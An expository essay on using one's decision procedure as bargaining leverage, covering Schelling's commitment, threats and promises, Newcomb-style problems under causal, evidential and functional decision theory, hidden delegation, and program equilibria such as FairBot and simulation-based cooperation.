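# Using a decision procedure as leverage in bargaining

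## What does it mean to bargain with the way one decides?

Bargaining theory studies how agents who would all gain from an agreement, but prefer different agreements, settle on one. Most of it concerns the offers the parties make and the deals they turn down. But if others can predict how an agent would decide, its way of deciding also affects them, including how it would decide in situations that never arise. Whether the agent can use that effect to win better terms is a question for both game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on the choices of others, and decision theory, which studies what makes a choice rational.

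Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide. Alice makes a single offer, in whole units, and if Bob refuses it, neither gets anything. If Bob accepts anything better than nothing, Alice can offer him 1 unit and keep 99. Now suppose Bob will refuse any offer below 40, and Alice knows it. An offer of 39 would bring her nothing, so she offers 40 and keeps 60. Bob's rule has raised her offer by 39 units before he has done anything. The two cases differ only in how he would respond to offers below 40, which Alice does not make when she knows his rule.

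The difficulty appears if Alice offers 30 anyway. Bob must then give up 30 units to keep to his rule, even though the rule can no longer improve her offer. Refusing 30 is a poor act, but it follows from a way of deciding that serves Bob well as long as Alice knows about it before she makes her offer. His rule gives him leverage, meaning that it makes Alice's outcome depend on whether she does what he wants.

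### The terms of the problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represented two-person bargaining as a set of points on a graph. Each point stands for a possible agreement, and its coordinates are the two parties' utilities, which measure how much each party wants that outcome. One point stands for no cooperation. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines the problem as a compact convex set S in the plane together with a point s in S, which is what the players get without an agreement and is now usually called the disagreement point. Roughly, "compact" means that S is bounded and includes its edges, and "convex" means that the parties can always toss a coin between two deals. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) uses the same pair and ties the disagreement point to the parties' outside options, the things each falls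 back on when talks fail. For Alice and Bob, S contains every pair of non-negative amounts that add up to at most 100, and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

The disagreement point matters a good deal. Nash derived from a few assumptions, including equal bargaining skill, that the parties should settle where the product of their gains over disagreement is largest. If utility equals units, each gets 50. If Bob had a fallback worth 30, they would maximise a × (b − 30), which gives Alice 35 and Bob 65. Bob's floor of 40 instead rules out the deals that give him less than 40. It doesn't change the disagreement point, because he still gets nothing if talks fail.

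An agent's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, write it as the maximum, over the agent's own actions, of its minimum payoff over everyone else's actions. It can differ from the disagreement point, the payoffs if no deal is made, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that Bob can work with Carol for 30 units if he makes no deal with Alice, and that Alice could spend 5 units to reduce his payoff from that arrangement to 10. If they disagree and she leaves the arrangement alone, she gets 0 and Bob gets 30; if she spoils it, she gets −5 and he gets 10. Bob's security level is 10 in either case. Nash avoided this complication in 1950 by assuming that neither party could affect the other without consent, which makes the two quantities equal.

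### Why the values have to differ

If Alice and Bob both meant to give everything to the same charity, neither would mind who got how many units. They would still have to agree on a division, and people who cannot talk to each other can fail even at that. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) uses Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty to distinguish pure conflict, pure coordination and bargaining. The two are on separate trains and cannot communicate, and each must choose whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win by meeting at any station, it is pure coordination. If both gain from meeting but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another, it is bargaining.

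Different tastes also make many deals possible. Nash gives the example of Bill and Jack, who swap belongings without money. In the trade that maximises the product of their gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, by the values Nash assigns to the goods. If Jack keeps the knife, Bill gains 6 and Jack gains 7. Both trades are efficient, meaning no other trade would make one man better off without making the other worse off. Bill prefers the first and Jack the second, and appealing to mutual benefit cannot decide between them.

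In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) distinguished the distributional side of bargaining, which concerns who gets how much, from the search for deals that help everyone. He thought reasoning alone could not settle the division, because whatever terms one party insists on, that party would accept a little less rather than have no deal, and the other party knows it.

### Binding oneself

Schelling argued that a bargainer can fix the outcome by giving up the freedom to retreat: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled in 1993 that he had come up with the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself, and that he then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

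His example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the house is worth more than that to the buyer, so he won't believe him if he just says $16,000 is his limit. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. At a price of $17,000, the forfeit would turn his $3,000 gain into a $2,000 loss. Any price above $16,000 now leaves him worse off than not buying (a $4,000 forfeit would have been enough), so a seller who sees the bet must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

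A commitment in this sense is a voluntary step that removes some of one's own later choices or penalizes them too heavily to be worth taking. Schelling described three ways it can fail. If the other side doesn't see and understand the commitment, the bargainer has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller might also offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, which would reopen the bargaining. And if the seller has made a bet of her own, there is no sale.

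Bob's floor serves the same purpose as the bet, but without the third party. This is an improvement because Alice has nobody to pay off, but nothing outside Bob punishes him if he weakens and takes the 30. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (November 2026) models a similar commitment. A responder approves or rejects a proposer's policies, sometimes without information about them. If she committed to rejecting proposals whenever she is uninformed, the proposer would moderate more often. In some examples he gains too, because her commitment curbs his own temptation to cherry-pick. In a fixed split, by contrast, whatever Bob gains from his floor comes out of Alice's share.

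Bob's rule is a conditional commitment, a binding policy whose action depends on what the other side does or has committed to do. Two such policies can be incompatible. Bastianello and Ismail imagine two people planning a holiday. If the first will go if and only if the second goes, and the second will go if and only if the first stays home, no outcome satisfies both policies.

Carol's offer helps distinguish outside options, threats and promises. Bob uses an outside option when he turns down 25 because Carol will give him 30, and refusing benefits him whatever effect it has on Alice. If he told Alice he would refuse, Schelling would call it a warning, not a threat. If Alice declares that she will spoil the arrangement with Carol unless Bob accepts 15, she is making a threat, which is a commitment to harm another agent unless it complies, where doing the harm also leaves the threatener worse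 off. If Bob believes her, he prefers 15 to the 10 she would leave him. If he refuses, she has to spend 5 units to carry out the threat, when doing so can no longer benefit her. A promise also binds an agent to something it may later prefer not to do, but for the other party's benefit, as when Alice promises to pay Bob and he must start work before she does. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, without which it could hardly persuade anyone to lend it money.

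By Schelling's test, an act is a threat if the person threatening it would rather not carry it out when the time comes. Bob's refusal of 30 is itself a threat by this test, since he loses 30 by refusing and Alice loses 70. But refusing puts Alice back at her disagreement point, while spoiling Carol's offer pushes Bob below his. How much this difference matters depends on whether the parties agree about where the disagreement point lies, and often they do not.

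### Acts and procedures

Schelling's bargainers mostly bind themselves by doing something, such as placing a bet or sending a representative who cannot exceed his instructions. A bargainer might also be bound just by deciding in a certain way. An agent's decision procedure is the whole process by which it turns its evidence and values into a choice, including how it would choose in situations that never arise. Alice could make 101 different offers, and Bob could accept or reject each one, so there are 2^101 possible rules for how he responds. Bob only has to answer the offer Alice actually makes, but how he would answer the others still affects what she offers. His procedure also includes how he arrives at a rule and whether he abandons it when he is actually offered 30 units. Decision theorists disagree about whether he should abandon it then.

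Their standard test is Newcomb's problem, given here with the figures from *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023). One box visibly holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. An agent may take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor that has been right in 99% of earlier cases has put the million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

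Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes. The money is already in place, so they take both boxes, which gains them $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever it holds.

Under evidential decision theory, an act is as good as the outcome an agent should expect on learning that they had chosen it. Agents who take only the closed box should expect $990,000 on average, and those who take both should expect $11,000, so an evidential theorist takes only the closed box and leaves the $1,000.

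An agent using updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, chooses the best policy. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines this as the mapping from observations to actions that is best according to the agent's prior beliefs. The agent therefore follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation, and it too leaves the $1,000.

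The evidential and updateless answers differ when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts a million in the second box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the million, to take only that box. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, an agent that can already see the million learns nothing more about it from its own choice, so an evidential agent now takes both boxes, as a causal agent does. An updateless agent still takes only the second box, because the million is there as a result of that policy. Bob is in much the same position when he sees an offer of 30. Causal and evidential reasoning both favor accepting, since 30 is better than nothing. Updateless reasoning favors refusing if a policy of refusing would have raised his expected share, as judged before the offer was made.

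Causal theorists reply that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. A causal Bob would swallow a pill that made him refuse 30 if he could do so before Alice chose her offer. Without the pill, he accepts the 30. Both sides can therefore agree that being bound is useful, but they disagree about whether an agent needs some device to bind it. The 2026 essay *A high-level model of AI bargaining* leaves that dispute open and treats the resolution to decide by updateless decision theory as a commitment in itself. Either way, Alice has to find out whether Bob has really made that commitment.

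### Three routes to another agent's outcome

Bob's way of deciding does nothing to Alice by itself. Something has to connect it to what she does.

The simplest connection is prediction, in which Alice estimates how Bob would act and plans around the estimate. People do this with little evidence. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Software can offer better evidence. According to *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), source code determines an AI agent's behaviour, so others can sometimes predict it by inspecting the code or running a copy. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) shows that when someone subsidises such simulation, the simulated player in effect moves first and the simulator responds.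 It also identifies games in which simulation leaves both players worse off. Prediction raises the questions of how accurate it must be, how private information affects it, and whether Alice should give in to a threat she can foresee.

Reading each other's procedures goes further, because Alice's can then take Bob's as an input, and his can take hers. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, one sample program for Alice demands everything, leaving Bob with nothing, if she can prove that his program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two disagree. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. One-sided prediction does not have this problem. Which agreements two such agents can enforce depends on this mutual reading, as do the hopes of using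 conditional commitments to avoid a race to commit first, or of making a failed bargain less harmful.

The remaining connection between players is correlation, which requires no contact. Conitzer and Oesterheld treat it separately from reading code, and consider an AI system that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with similar training. In this game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation (a payoff of 3 each, in their version) to joint defection (1 each). If the two tend to choose alike, one player's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate, though it does not cause the other to do so. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Brams in 1975 and Lewis in 1979 noted that this situation closely resembles Newcomb's problem.

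It is less clear that correlation gives anyone leverage. Suppose Alice and Bob each write down a demand in private, and each gets what they wrote only if the two demands add up to 100 or less. If they reason alike, Bob should expect that if he writes 60, Alice will too, and both will get nothing. This kind of similarity favours 50. For Bob to get more than half, Alice would have to give way when he is firm, and it is hard to see why she would if they think the same way. Whether agents that never interact can have leverage over each other depends on whether their choices are linked in some less symmetrical way.

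## When does being predictable win better terms?

Bob's rule raised Alice's offer from 1 to 40 because she knew about it for certain. Usually she would have only an estimate, based on his reputation, his manner or his source code, and it would sometimes be wrong. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) models players who foresee each other perfectly, whereas here only Alice predicts, and she does so imperfectly.

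### How well Alice has to read Bob

Suppose Bob is either a refuser, who turns down anything below 40, or a pushover, who accepts any positive offer. Alice identifies his type correctly with probability a, whichever type he is. She offers 40 if she thinks he is a refuser and 10 if she thinks he is a pushover.

Suppose Alice reads Bob correctly with probability a. If Bob is a refuser, he gets 40 when she reads him correctly. When she misreads him, she offers 10 and he turns it down, so his expected share is 40a. If he is a pushover, he gets 10 when she reads him correctly and 40 when she doesn't, for an expected share of 10a + 40(1 − a), or 40 − 30a. Refusing is better only if 40a is more than 40 − 30a, so a must exceed 4/7, or about 57%. If Alice is only guessing and is right half the time, a refuser expects 20 and a pushover 25. If she is right 90% of the time, they expect 36 and 13.

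That is not a demanding standard, but it depends on how much the refuser loses when Alice misreads him. If she offers H to an apparent refuser and L to an apparent pushover, her accuracy a must exceed H/(2H − L). With H = 40 and a lower offer of 1, she needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. With a lower offer of 30, she needs to be right more than 80% of the time, because the refuser loses 30 when she misreads him and gains only 10 when she reads him correctly.

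It also matters which mistakes Alice makes. The pushover's expected share is higher because she sometimes mistakes him for a refuser and offers him more than she needs to. Suppose she never makes that mistake, but still recognises a true refuser with probability a. The pushover now gets 10 every time, and refusing is better if 40a is more than 10, so the threshold falls to 1/4. Let r be the chance that she recognises a refuser and e the chance that she mistakes a pushover for one. Then refusing is better if r is greater than 1/4 + 3e/4. If she is just as likely to see a refuser in either man, r equals e and refusing is never better.

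This assumes that Alice wants to make those two offers. An offer of 10 leaves her 90 if Bob is a pushover and nothing if he is a refuser, while an offer of 40 leaves her 60 either way. She should offer 40 only if she thinks the chance that he is a refuser is above 1/3, which depends partly on how common refusers are. If she reads responders correctly 90% of the time and one in twenty is a refuser, the chance that an apparent refuser is a real one is just under a third. She therefore offers him 10 anyway, so when refusers are rare, a refuser can be quite easy to recognize and still gain nothing from it. At the same accuracy, if more than 82% of responders are refusers, she offers everyone 40, including the pushovers. At an accuracy of exactly 4/7, making the two different offers suits her only if refusers make up between 27% and 40% of the responders she meets.

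### Parfit's hitchhiker

The same calculation applies to promises. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), she can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die is as bad for the traveller as losing $1 million. Once in the city, a causal agent has nothing to gain by paying. An evidential agent already knows it is safe, so paying would be evidence only that it is $1,000 poorer. Both would keep the money, and since both know this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay.

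In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) works through the problem with a driver whose predictions are right only 70% of the time, counting death as a $1,000,000 loss. A traveller who would pay has a 70% chance of losing $1,000 and a 30% chance of dying, for an expected loss of $300,700. A traveller who wouldn't pay has a 70% chance of dying and a 30% chance of a free ride, for an expected loss of $700,000.

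If the rescue is worth V and the driver charges c, being someone who pays is better when the driver's predictive accuracy exceeds V/(2V − c). This is Bob's formula, with the value of the rescue in place of the higher offer and the fare in place of the lower one. If the driver charges $1,000, she has to be right just over 50% of the time, and if she charges $750,000, more than 80% of the time. Topper's inequality for the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem reduces to the same condition.

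Bob's policy leaves him worse off only when Alice misreads him, so with a perfect reader he would never have to refuse anything. The traveller, by contrast, pays only when the driver has read them correctly. If the driver never believed a liar, any chance of being believed would make honesty worthwhile, whereas Bob would still need Alice to recognise him more than a quarter of the time.

### Commitment without a device

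A causal agent in the desert would sign an enforceable contract to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent using their functional decision theory doesn't need one. Such an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome.

In the city, a causal agent compares paying with not paying and holds the driver's earlier judgment fixed. A functional agent imagines its decision function giving a different answer and works out what else would be different. That includes the driver's judgment, because she reached it by modelling how the traveller decides. In Topper's notation, the causal agent evaluates do(a), which sets the action to a and traces its effects. The functional agent evaluates do(FDT(x) = a), which sets the output of the decision function for the whole problem x. With the 70% driver, the functional agent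 compares −$300,700 for paying with −$700,000 for not paying, so it pays, even though it is already safe.

Topper calls this "costless commitment". The traveller posts no bond and doesn't have to foresee the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares make the general claim that agents that follow functional decision theory act as they would ideally have committed themselves to act. Topper adds that the commitment works only as well as the other side can predict what the agent will do.

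The binding itself requires no sacrifice, but the traveller still pays the $1,000, and a misread Bob still gives up 10 units. The reasoning is also hard. A fixed function gives only one answer to a given problem, so asking what would follow if it gave another is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to answer such questions and call this their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. Topper says that nobody has a method for working out from raw data what depends on such a function. In the desert puzzle, the driver's accuracy is given, but a real Bob would have to work out how far Alice's offer depends on the way he decides.

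A commitment made without putting anything at stake leaves no evidence to show the other side. Schelling's house buyer could show the seller his bet. Bob has only his way of deciding, and someone who would give in under pressure could claim to decide the same way.

### Visible and hidden commitments

Alice needs to know only whether Bob would refuse 10 units, not why. He might follow a decision theory, be proud, or have hired someone to bargain for him. Economists have studied hired bargainers most closely. A player can give an agent irreversible instructions, which *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats as a commitment device, or write a contract that gives the agent a reason to be tough.

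In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) let players hire agents under contracts that everyone knows about. They proved that any Pareto optimal (efficient) outcome can then become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy remains the best choice at every point the game could reach, so the outcome doesn't depend on an empty threat. This is a strong result about visible contracts, but it is less useful to someone who wants a bigger share, because when Alice and Bob divide 100 units, every division that uses up all the units is Pareto optimal, including 60–40 and 40–60.

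Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract works as a commitment when the other side can't see it. He found that it doesn't in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, provided two conditions are common knowledge: some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and the agent and employer have the same preferences over income and effort. If Alice can't see Bob's contract, changing it doesn't change her offer, so Bob may as well have his agent do whatever he would have done himself. Katz thought the two conditions would typically fail, in which case terms that an employer writes only to motivate an agent or share risk may commit the agent as a side effect.

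Hidden contracts can also matter if the other side can see that there is an agent. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use a small version of Alice and Bob's game. The proposer can make a low offer, which gives her $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives her $1 and the responder $5. The responder can hire an agent under a tough or a weak contract. The tough contract rewards the agent for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one, while the weak contract rewards accepting either. If the proposer can read the contract, the responder picks the tough one and gets the high offer.

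If the proposer sees only that the responder has hired an agent, she has to guess whether the agent's contract is tough or weak. The high offer brings her $1 for certain, and the low offer brings her $5 if the contract is weak, so she makes the high offer only if she thinks the probability of a tough contract is at least 4/5. There are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would see at least a 1/5 chance that any agent had a weak contract, so the low offer would be at least as good for her. In the other, he hires an agent, usually on a tough contract, and gets the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok think the second is more plausible, since nobody would pay an agent to accept an offer that he could accept himself for free.

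That argument works because hiring an agent costs something, which gives Alice a clue that Bob's private resolution to refuse does not. It also assumes that the responder and his agent can't renegotiate once play begins. Fershtman and Kalai (1997) similarly found in *Unobserved Delegation* that unobservable delegation can help. The size of the benefit depends on the kind of delegation, whether the game can be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

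David Gauthier made a related argument about character in *Morals by Agreement*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, he called people transparent if others can see their intentions completely. Others often predict us successfully, so we are at least "translucent", though nobody thinks we are transparent. Gauthier's constrained maximizers cooperate with people who have the same disposition, while straightforward maximizers do whatever is best for them at the time.

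Topper's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma let us calculate how translucent people must be for constrained maximizers to do better than straightforward ones. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 1. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. One who meets a straightforward maximizer wrongly trusts him with probability q. Compared with a payoff of 4, a constrained maximizer on average gains 3pr and loses 3q(1 − r), while a straightforward one gains 6qr. Constrained maximizers therefore do better if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r. If they make up half the population, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to trust a straightforward maximizer. If they make up only a tenth,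 they must be more than eleven times as likely, so being rare is a disadvantage for them, as it is for refusers.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's model by adding accidental exploitation, but concludes that the argument may hold only for a single person joining a population of simple rule-followers, not of rational agents. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out the reasoning in two steps: it is rational to acquire a disposition to constraint because of how others will then treat you, and once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. A causal theorist can accept the first step and reject the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention when ignoring it would bring a gain, and conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for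 agents than as intentions a player forms during a game.

Topper ran a simulation of designed agents with these payoffs. It started with equal numbers of functional agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The defectors stand in for causal agents. Each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. In the first generation the functional agents averaged 6.8, the defectors 6.1 and the cooperators 3.1. The functional agents came to dominate once the signal was right about 65% of the time. At 60% or below they always defected, and spread at the same rate as the defectors. However, the causal agents had no way to commit, and the signal tracked each agent's actual type. The simulation therefore measures how much an agent gains when others recognise its cooperative disposition.

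Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's 2007 paper *Evolution of Preferences* models a population whose preferences evolve. Randomly matched players act on their preferences, and their material payoffs determine how many offspring they have. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium. Every strict equilibrium, where any player who alone changes strategy does worse, is then stable.

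When players can only partly see each other's preferences, stability can depend on how clearly they see them. Dekel and colleagues found that a strict equilibrium may stop being stable if players see each other's preferences perfectly, even very rarely, because a mutant can cooperate when it recognises another mutant and otherwise behave like everyone else. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable, no matter how often players receive it. Both results are about efficiency, and they don't show that evolution would favour tough bargainers over soft ones.

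### Does it pay to keep a policy nobody saw?

If a proposer knows nothing about Bob and offers everyone 10, Bob gains nothing by refusing. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, bases a general objection on cases like this. Agents benefit when others observe them and respond favorably. It doesn't follow that agents who never had a chance to influence anyone benefit from acting as they would have wanted to commit to acting. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and disputes only the claim that agents who reason this way will acquire more resources than causal agents, who can also make commitments when it helps.

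Suppose some proposers read Bob perfectly and the rest offer everyone 10. If he refuses low offers from all of them, he does better than a pushover only if more than a quarter of the proposers read him. If he can tell the proposers apart and refuses low offers only from those who read him, he gets 40 from them and 10 from the others, which is better than either alternative. Functional decision theory also distinguishes between the two kinds of proposer. Topper notes that when nothing but the agent's own action depends on its decision function, the theory recommends the same action as causal decision theory. A Bob who follows functional decision theory therefore also takes 10 from a proposer who knows nothing about him.

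The dispute is about cases where the link is less clear. In one, counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. On tails it asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. DiGiovanni sees no advantage in paying if the agent is already being asked for the money and never had a chance to commit.

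In a second case, closer to bargaining, an agent has reason to prefer an aggressive demand, and the others will commit before they can see what it has chosen. DiGiovanni doubts that selection favours a fair demand here. The agent would need some other reason to make one, such as a strong link between its reasoning and the others', but even agents that use the same decision theory may model the problem differently or notice different evidence.

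In the comments, interstice replied that causal agents would want to commit in advance to paying in all such situations, including unforeseen ones, because they would otherwise expect to end up with less. If they do commit, they have in effect adopted the other theory. DiGiovanni answered that committing has causal benefits only where it changes what others expect, so a causal agent has no reason to commit in other cases. Chris_Leong argued, much like interstice, that if causal agents often turn themselves into functional ones, it is fair to say that causal decision theory is losing. Vladimir_Nesov doubted that such agents would start out causal, since whatever adopts a decision theory probably had no settled view before.

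Writers also disagree about how much people reveal about their plans. Topper cites poker as evidence that our faces give them away. DiGiovanni, answering similar examples from Soares, argues that we control a poker face causally, to send signals that benefit us. Chris_Leong objects that trying to look like someone who won't fold is not quite the same as being someone who won't.

I think DiGiovanni is right about an agent that can tell when others are reading it and keep a separate policy for those occasions.

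 interstice's reply has more force where it can't. An Alice who reads source code can see a rule that treats informed and uninformed proposers differently, but one who judges Bob by his past conduct may count every low offer he accepted against him.

### What leverage requires

Bob's policy improves his terms only if Alice predicts it, can still change her offer, loses something if he refuses, and believes he would go through with it.

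Being predictable helps Bob only if Alice can predict his response before the offer is set. If her employer has already fixed the offer at 10, she may know exactly what Bob will do but be unable to change it, and he gets nothing if he refuses.

Alice also has to need the deal. Suppose Dave would give her 65 units for the same thing. If Bob insists on 40, she would keep only 60, so she goes to Dave. If Bob insists on 30, she would keep 70, so she deals with him. However well Alice predicts Bob, he can't get more than she would lose by walking away. If he backs his demand with a threat to harm her, she may also have reason to adopt a policy of ignoring threats.

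The driver may see that the traveller sincerely means to pay and still doubt that they will once they are safe. Alice may likewise doubt that Bob will refuse a low offer. He can try to convince her by announcing his policy, if the announcement reaches her before she makes her offer, or by refusing low offers from others where she can see it, though that makes gains across several games relevant. For a single offer, only Alice's belief when she makes it matters. A pushover she mistakes for a refuser gets the same 40 as a real one, and the two behave differently only if she offers less.

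## What can two agents enforce when each can read the other's procedure?

So far only Alice has read the other agent's procedure. If Bob can read hers too, each can make their choice depend on how the other would decide. Game theorists usually study this by modeling the players as computer programs, because a program can take another program's complete source code as input.

### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action in an ordinary game, and the players get that game's payoffs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player can gain by changing only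 their own program.

Most of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma. In Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. McAfee described the same program in 1984 and Howard in 1988, according to Oesterheld's note.

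The two programs cooperate only if their code matches character for character. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that they will defect if someone adds a comment to one of them, or writes one in Python and the other in C++. Players who write their programs separately will probably defect even if both meant to cooperate.

### Cooperating on proof

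Critch's own program, called FairBot or DUPOC (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), bases its choice on what the other program will do, not on how its author wrote it. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit this program, because it never cooperates with a defector.

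When the program meets its own copy, both cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. This result is harder to see, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why both programs cooperate. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. Since they are copies, either both cooperate or neither does. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof of P, so anyone who reads the code can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true". According to Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove this statement can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

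Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version of the theorem for searches of limited length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove the result about two copies (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

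Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though the rule sounds more trusting. The argument from Löb's theorem doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it works just as well with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. In a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld explains that, in general, both programs take whichever action they look for a proof of.

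Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when the trusting program meets the one that demands proof of cooperation. Swapping the two actions turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. The demanding program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 4 and the trusting program gets 0. This is not an equilibrium, because the trusting player would get 3 by switching to the demanding program.

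### Cooperating on simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that runs the other program instead of proving things about it. It cooperates immediately with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

Each program in the chain of simulations has a small probability e of cooperating at once instead of starting another simulation, which keeps two copies from running each other forever. The chance that the chain reaches n simulations is (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − e)/e, or 99 if e is 1%. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier program copies the answer of the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate, however small e is.

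Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. With this program, the earlier rounds are only simulated.

A smaller e requires more computation, but a larger e lets defectors gain more. Against this program, a player who always defects gets 4 with probability e and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3e. This exceeds the 3 from cooperating when e is above 2/3, the same limit as in Oesterheld's 2022 note.

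The same note shows that the proof program and the simulation program cooperate with each other and that neither player gains by switching programs. Because the simulation program copies its opponent, playing against it is much like playing against a copy of oneself. The exact-copy program defects against both.

| Opponent | Exact-copy program | Proof program | Simulation program |
|---|---|---|---|
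| Identical program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Same program with a comment added | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Program that always defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates with probability e |

The proof and simulation programs get only 3 from an opponent that always cooperates, when they could get 4 by defecting. PrudentBot, a variant of the proof program, defects against this opponent. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An agent that cooperates with everyone therefore has no leverage over PrudentBot. However, Oesterheld told Filan that exploiting such an agent can be a mistake, because its author may have chosen it at random from a set of programs, some of which cooperate only with opponents that treat unconditional cooperators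 well.

### Which outcomes programs can enforce

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce much more than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Any outcome that the players can produce through some combination of strategies, including randomised ones, is the result of some program equilibrium if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. In two-player games where players can randomise, this minimum is the player's security level. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems, and similar ones exist for repeated games.

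The proof extends the exact-copy program. All the players submit the same text, which sets out what each of them does in the chosen outcome and how the others will punish any player whose program is different. A player who submits something else gets no more than the minimum, and so gains nothing by switching. No equilibrium between two players can give either of them less than their security level, because that player could submit a program that ignores the other and plays the safest strategy.

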